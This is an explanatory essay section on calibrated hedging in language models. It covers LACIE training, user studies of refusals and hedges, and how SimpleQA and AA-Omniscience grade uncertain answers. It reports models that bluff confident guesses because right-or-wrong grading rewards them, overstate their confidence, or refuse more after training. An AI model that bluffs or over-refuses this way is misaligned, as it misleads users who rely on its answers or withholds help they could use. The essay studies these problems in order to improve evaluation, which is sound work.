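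In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", although many thought a label was enough for a simple question. One wanted a percentage for a question about a drug because it concerned health. But Kim and colleagues cite research in which people found verbal expressions more intuitive and even experts misread numerical ones.

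Stating confidence as a number also doesn't tell readers what "confidence" means. One interviewee assumed that a very confident chatbot had double-checked its answer, and another thought confidence meant that the answer was faithful to a source. Someone who reads "90%" as "verified" may not visit the archive to check the answer. If accurate, wording such as "about nine in ten answers like this are right" would rule out that reading.

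### LACIE: training a speaker with a listener

Readers also judge confidence by tone and detail. A model that describes watching a film "on the big screen" sounds knowledgeable, even though it made up the memory. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) train a model on these implicit signals as well as on hedges by rewarding it according to how a listener reacts.

The speaker, Mistral-7B, answers each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, in a sentence or two that should convey its confidence. The listener, a second copy of Mistral-7B, sees each response with the answer blanked out and is instructed to pretend it knows nothing and judge only by the phrasing. When the answers were visible, the listener tended to accept those it would have given itself. A response counts as accepted if the listener gives a probability above 0.66 of accepting it.

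Each response then falls into one of four groups:

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Best | Middle |
| Answer is wrong | Worst | Best |

The trainer pairs responses to the same question and uses preference training to make the better one more likely. If the museum opened in 1989, "I think 1987, but I'm really not sure" ranks above "1987. I remember the opening well." If it opened in 1987, the order is reversed. The ranking treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, as the plaque-buyer would want. Band and colleagues also train with a simulated reader, but theirs assigns a probability to each possible answer, while this listener only accepts or rejects the answer it is given.

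Training with the simulated listener raised the AUROC of the acceptance probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama3-70B. Training that preferred right answers to wrong ones, without a listener, reached 0.58 and 0.65, so the listener improved the AUROC beyond what training for correctness achieved.

### How people responded to LACIE

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed five online workers answers to 100 questions from the original and trained versions of Mistral. They presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game and excluded questions whose answers the workers already knew. The numbers of correctly rejected errors below follow from the published totals:

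| | Original model | With LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and rejected only one more right answer. A quiz-writer who gains one point for each right answer used and loses one for each wrong answer used would see their score rise from −1 to +13. The plaque-buyer would still lose heavily, because 17 of the 47 accepted answers were wrong.

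Workers earned a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. They lost a point for accepting a wrong answer and half a point for rejecting a right one. Under this scheme, the results in the table come to 6 points for the original model and 33.5 for LACIE. Rejecting every answer would have earned about 23 points with either model. Workers would therefore have done better to ignore the original model's answers, but they did better with LACIE than if it had refused every question.

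The sample is very small. The workers were told that accepting an error was worse than rejecting a right answer, and they couldn't look anything up, so ordinary readers may pay less attention to tone than they did.

Some of the improvement also comes from refusal. After training, Mistral gave no usable answer to 25.3% of the 1,000 test questions, up from 0.8%, although the training data contained no refusals. The original model had correctly answered 33.4% of the questions that the trained model left unanswered. Training therefore lost about 8 of the original model's 55 right answers per 100 questions. For Llama3-70B, the same calculation gives a loss of about 15 out of 58. The human test didn't show this loss because both versions happened to have 37 right answers in it.

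Models already tuned for chat gave mixed results. After LACIE, the chat version of Llama3-70B declined only 4.6% of questions, up from 2.3%, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 73%. Its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.70, a smaller gain than the base model's. But the chat version of Mistral-7B declined 29.4% of questions, up from 13.8%, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 37%.

Confident answers also became more forceful. When asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered December, stated 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might find such a model annoying to work with. A model that learns to sound authoritative when it is probably right may also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

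### Do people prefer decisive answers?

A developer might hesitate to add hedges because users like definite answers. Nahar and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence for this, though it tested refusals rather than hedges. They had 599 people rate 18 replies to questions about health, law and other subjects. Some replies were true and others deliberately false, and each person saw zero, two or four refusals.

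On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2. Definite answers scored 1.9 points higher than refusals on average. Even false answers scored higher than refusals, although people rated them 0.8 points less accurate than true ones.

When a system refused some questions, people rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. People who strongly disliked uncertainty gave refusing systems lower overall ratings and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

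Hedged answers may also incur this penalty, even though they still offer something to use. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although they improved people's accuracy the most. With impersonal hedges, willingness was 3.36, which was not a significant change. A developer who trains on user ratings could easily remove first-person hedges, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues for evidence that the data used in such training already penalizes hedging.

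Other evidence suggests that the preference depends on the situation. Everyone interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), annotators judging 500 dialogues in five languages favoured replies that asked, confirmed or hedged when the assistant was unsure what the user wanted. This is only weak evidence here because the assistant was unsure about a person's tastes rather than about facts. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty in science news had no overall effect.

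Satisfaction is also a poor measure of benefit. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study lost nothing by believing a false answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, people whose AI never hedged rated its trustworthiness at 3.90 out of 5, but they answered fewer questions correctly than people with no AI.

### Do frequent hedges stop being read?

Readers could learn to ignore hedges that appear everywhere, as they do standard warnings. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots all warn that they can make mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, a few participants already suspected that the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system seem more human.

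Repetition weakened the effect of explanations for refusing. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, a brief reason such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 replies were refusals. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Raters likewise found LoGU's answers less helpful when expressions of doubt made up 60% of the training texts instead of 20%.

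Kim and colleagues hedged half the answers, and participants still relied less on the hedged ones. But participants saw only eight questions in a single session, and the researchers warn that people may behave differently with repeated use. Over months of hedged answers, readers could start paying less attention, or they could learn which phrases to take seriously.

What readers learn should depend on how informative the hedges are. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models added unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, with an AUROC of just 0.56. The published rates imply that about 17 of every 100 answers were hedged, and about 11 of those were wrong. About 33 of the 83 unhedged answers were wrong.

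A quiz-writer who noticed these hedges and dropped the 17 answers would raise the total gain from about 11 to 16. The person buying a plaque would have no reason to notice the hedges, since they would have to check the unhedged answers too.

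## Do benchmarks reward graded answers, and do current models give them?

Developers compare models by their scores on public tests, so they have little reason to train a model to hedge well if the tests give no credit for it. Three prominent tests that use short factual questions are SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. In each, another language model follows written instructions to grade the tested model's answer against a reference answer.

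### How the tests grade "probably 1987"

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Answers are graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The instructions allow hedges, but a hedge doesn't change the grade. One sample answer graded as correct names Barack Obama's two daughters, then adds that the model isn't sure and would have to double check. A wrong name is graded as incorrect even if it follows "it is possible that".

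Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removed duplicates and faulty reference answers, and revised the grading instructions. To find weak points in the grading, they had the old grader mark each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were a recurring cause. Under the new instructions, a reply that mentions several candidates must settle on one, and the grader judges that one. Otherwise the reply counts as not attempted, so listing guesses without choosing one earns no credit.

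*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6,000-question test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One of the test's four grades, "partially correct", is for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. A reply that begins by admitting ignorance counts as not attempted, even if it then names the right person as one of two possibilities.

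The table applies these instructions to the museum example, assuming that the museum did open in 1987:

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably 1987" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Probably 1987, possibly 1989" | Probably incorrect | Correct | Unclear |
| "I don't know, but it could be 1987 or 1989" | Probably incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted |
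| "The late 1980s" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Partially correct or incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

If the museum opened in 1989, "probably 1987" is incorrect on all three tests, as a plain "1987" is and "1987, about 10%" would be. AA-Omniscience has no explicit rule for such hedges, but its grader has to judge whether the answer matches the reference, and "probably" doesn't affect that.

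Less specific answers also score poorly. Both SimpleQA graders treat "more than 50k" as not attempted when the reference is 120k, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. AA-Omniscience's instructions define a partially correct answer as one that is nearly complete, but one of their examples marks "1.5" as incorrect because the full software version is 1.5.0. Even an answer graded partially correct scores zero on AA-Omniscience, the same as a refusal.

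Other researchers have adapted SimpleQA's instructions, with different rules for hedged answers. *SealQA* (2025), a test for models that search the web, keeps the rule that a hedged error is an error. In *Cortex* (2026), the "not attempted" grade also covers answers that express uncertainty or are too vague. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead tells the grader to count even random guesses as attempts and to ignore the wording around them. "I'm not sure, perhaps 1987" could therefore be graded "not attempted" in one paper and correct in another, which makes their results hard to compare for models that hedge often.

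### One hundred questions under each rule

Suppose three models have the same best answer to each of 100 questions. Each answer has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of the questions and a 30% chance on the other 50. This is a smaller version of the model B example from the first section.

The guessing model answers all 100 questions without stating its confidence and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The refusing model answers only the first 50 questions and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. The grading model gives the same 100 answers as the guessing model, but labels each with a confidence of "about 90%" or "about 30%".

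| Score | Guessing | Refusing | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions right | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| F-score (SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right minus wrong (AA-Omniscience) | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Right minus nine times wrong | −300 | 0 | −300 |
| Score for stated confidence | 20 | 40 | 45 |

The grading model gets the same score as the guessing model in every row but the last. That row uses Damani and colleagues' training reward, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for misstated confidence. It treats a plain answer as 100% confidence and a refusal as 0%.

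The F-score combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n questions not attempted, it equals

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues warn that this score always rewards a guess with at least a 50% chance of being right, but it also rewards many weaker guesses. If a model answers one more question instead of declining it, with a chance q of being right, the numerator grows by 2q on average and the denominator by 1. The score therefore rises whenever q is above c / (2c + 2i + n), which is half the model's current F-score. The refusing model has an F-score of 60%, so its threshold is 30%. Its chance of being right on the questions it declined is also 30%, which is why its score ties with the guessing model's.

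The threshold is lower still for a weaker model. GPT-4o has an F-score of 34.9% on SimpleQA Verified, so any guess with more than about a 17% chance of being right would raise its expected score. It answered 34% of the questions correctly and 63% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 answered 19% correctly and 16% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-4o ranks higher by F-score, 34.9 to 28.3, but subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives GPT-4o −28 and Claude Opus 4 +3.

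AA-Omniscience's index is this difference, as a percentage of all questions:

100 · (c − i) / (all questions)

Jackson and colleagues' index rewards a guess only if its chance of being right is above 50%, which matches the quiz-writer's stakes. A penalty of nine would raise the threshold to 90%, which matches the plaque-buyer's. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would score zero and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested, which is a weakness of the index. They suggest halving the penalty in a later version, which would lower the threshold to one third.

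The index also undervalues the grading model. A quiz-writer who read the stated confidences would ignore the 50 answers marked "about 30%" and gain 45 − 5 = 40 points from the others. The model scores only 20 on the index, which counts the ignored answers as if the quiz-writer had used them. A reader with less at stake, who loses only a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, would use all 100 answers and gain 50 points, compared with about 44 from the refusing model.

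The wording also affects the AA-Omniscience score. If the model that gives graded answers introduced its weaker ones with "I don't know, but it could be", they would count as not attempted and its score would rise from 20 to 40. Readers would still see every candidate, but they might not use the weaker ones, since Zhou and colleagues found that people almost never relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

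### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring rules help explain why hallucinations persist. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, apart from correction terms that are often small. Sorting is hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors but reproduce ordinary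 text very badly.

Developers could teach the model to admit ignorance during post-training, the second stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this because a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know", as it also does when training rewards only right answers. They compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. The student also has reason to be specific, since "September 30" might earn a point where "sometime in autumn" would not.

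"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests, including the coding test SWE-bench and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The paper argues that adding a few tests for hallucinations wouldn't solve this, because a model that expressed doubt honestly would still score lower on most other tests.

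The argument about expected scores is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. That would take an experiment in which developers changed only the scoring. The closest evidence is about training rewards rather than tests. Damani and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for right answers ended up highly confident in almost everything it said.

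Even when a test penalises errors, a model's wrong answers can have more than one explanation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It may have learned to guess in training, or it may have been unable to tell that it didn't know the date.

### What a stated penalty changes

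Kalai and colleagues propose to state the penalty in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle case, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

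Wu and colleagues used the same scoring in their training prompts. It makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Some national exams use similar penalties for wrong answers, and others, such as the American SAT, used to.

A hidden penalty would also discourage guessing, but Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for stating it. First, people will disagree about the right penalty, because the harm from an error depends on the user and the task. If the question states the threshold, the grading is objective even when the threshold is arbitrary. Second, a single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Without a stated threshold, the level of caution that scores best depends on the hidden penalty. AA-Omniscience adopts part of the proposal. Its instructions to models state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer,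 but not how much better.

They also want these penalties added to established tests, because developers already care about those scores. Giving models a search engine wouldn't remove the need for the penalties, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The proposal gives a model good reason to refuse when it has little confidence, but much less reason to give a graded answer. Suppose t is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model is 60% confident that the answer is 1987. "I don't know" scores zero. If the grader ignores the hedge, as SimpleQA's does, "1987, about 60%" scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. The test would reward the model for withholding an answer that the quiz-writer could have used.

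Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" because it ignores degrees of uncertainty and the size of an error. They mention hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal doubt, but don't analyze them. They also observe that stating confidence as a number can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

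The proposal leaves some room for partial answers. Under what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, a model gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. For a high t, that could be "the late 1980s" instead of "1987". This improves the model's score only if the grader gives credit for the range, and SimpleQA's grader would count it as not attempted. Kalai and colleagues' framework also counts a long answer, such as a biography, as an error if it contains one falsehood, although they suggest it would be natural to consider the number of errors.

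Asking a model the same question at several confidence thresholds could reveal more about its confidence. If it answers at 0.5 and declines at 0.75, its confidence should lie between the two. With enough thresholds, this would measure the same thing as a stated percentage. But Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found that models are poor at following instructions to answer only above a given confidence. Asking for a confidence once and applying the thresholds afterwards takes fewer queries and has worked better.

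### Measures that credit a stated confidence

One such measure is the curve that Yona and colleagues recommend, which plots right answers kept against errors made at every confidence cut-off. In the example of 100 questions, the grading model's curve has these points:

| Answers shown | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 40 |
| Only those marked "about 90%" | 45 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the guessing model's result and the second is the refusing model's. The same replies from the grading model can produce either result, depending on the cut-off, while each of the other two models can produce only one. This advantage shows up on a curve across cut-offs but not in a score taken at a single cut-off.

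Yona and colleagues say that researchers who claim to have reduced hallucinations should show that their method keeps more correct answers at the same error rate. They also recommend testing other abilities, because a model trained to decline questions about rare facts may become evasive about common ones or less helpful with code and reasoning.

Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If the grading model gave confidences of "about 45%" and "about 15%" instead, the curve would stay the same, but a quiz-writer would use none of its answers. A test for graded answers therefore also needs a measure that depends on the confidence values themselves, such as the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. If plain answers count as 100%, the grading model's average Brier penalty is 0.15. Halving its confidences raises the penalty to 0.26, and the guessing model's penalty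 is 0.40.

Testers could collect confidence figures using existing questions. Wei and colleagues asked models to answer SimpleQA questions with their best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Models were more often right when they stated higher confidence, but all of them overstated it. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, this frequency roughly matched its accuracy, making the frequency better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

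SimpleQA's main score doesn't include these results. Including them would favour models that state useful confidences when asked, but it wouldn't show whether a model hedges in ordinary conversation. To test that, one has to grade the answer and measure its wording separately. Tao and colleagues did this when they compared confidence expressed in words and in numbers, using SimpleQA's rules to grade the answers. The grading can ignore hedges in this design because the second measurement records them. LoGU's check on whether expressed doubts are justified serves a similar purpose for long answers.

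### What recent scores show about caution

OpenAI encourages hedging in its Model Spec, but its SimpleQA benchmark gives "probably 1987" and "1987" the same grade, so the grades don't measure whether a model follows that guidance.

Models from 2025 differed widely in how often they declined to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro left only 1% of questions unattempted and GPT-5 left 5%, while Claude Opus 4 left 65% and GPT-5 Mini 60%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which labels each response as aligned with the facts, hallucinated or abstained, found that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. It recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines tells the user where to find reliable information. This would help the plaque-buyer more than a bare refusal, but the model would still withhold its best guess.

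The index on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Two models released in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 44 and 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, so it got about 24% of the questions wrong. The next table compares this result with those of three models from the original paper. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from each model's accuracy and either its index or its hallucination rate.

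| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in the 2025 paper, 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1 gave nearly twice as many right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones, but it was much less likely to decline when it didn't know. This fits Yona and colleagues' argument that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and less by recognising what they don't know. But two models are weak evidence for a general trend, and the newer one may not have been asked exactly the same questions.

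The last column of the table is easy to misread. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

i / (all questions − c)

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of questions, but their hallucination rates are 26% and 73%, respectively. The rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and this total is larger for Haiku because it answered far fewer questions correctly. A user would still find Fable's answers more reliable, since about 74% of its attempts were right, compared with 42% of Haiku's, leaving aside partially correct answers.

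The same caution applies to *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, a 2026 newsletter article by karozieminski. It reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is the worst of the leading models for citations. The 86% figure means that GPT-5.5 seldom declined when it lacked the right answer, not that 86% of its answers were wrong.

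In a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable again has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the formula hasn't changed, Fable answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini's accuracy can be no higher than 68%, so it answered at most about 14% of the questions incorrectly and declined or partially answered at least 18%. Gemini therefore made fewer errors than Fable and withheld answers more often.

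Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, grade answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the model's system card, 60.1% of its answers on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, were correct and 12.9% were uncertain, which leaves 27.0% incorrect. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. A correct but hedged answer has to be graded either "correct" or "uncertain", so these figures don't show how many such answers the model gave.

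None of these tests reports hedged answers as a separate class. The results table for SimpleQA Verified has a "Hedged" column, but it shows the share of questions not attempted. An answer such as "probably 1987" counts as attempted, so the column excludes it.

The scores therefore don't measure how often the newest models hedge, or whether they hedge on the answers they get wrong. AA-Omniscience is also poorly suited to measuring hedges, because models are prompted to give just the answer, without an explanation. If half of Claude Fable 5.1's errors came with a clear warning in ordinary use, its users would face far fewer confident errors than they would expect from its score. But the warnings would be of little use if they were just as common on its right answers. A tester could distinguish these cases by counting five outcomes instead of three: plain right, hedged right, plain wrong, hedged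 wrong and refused.
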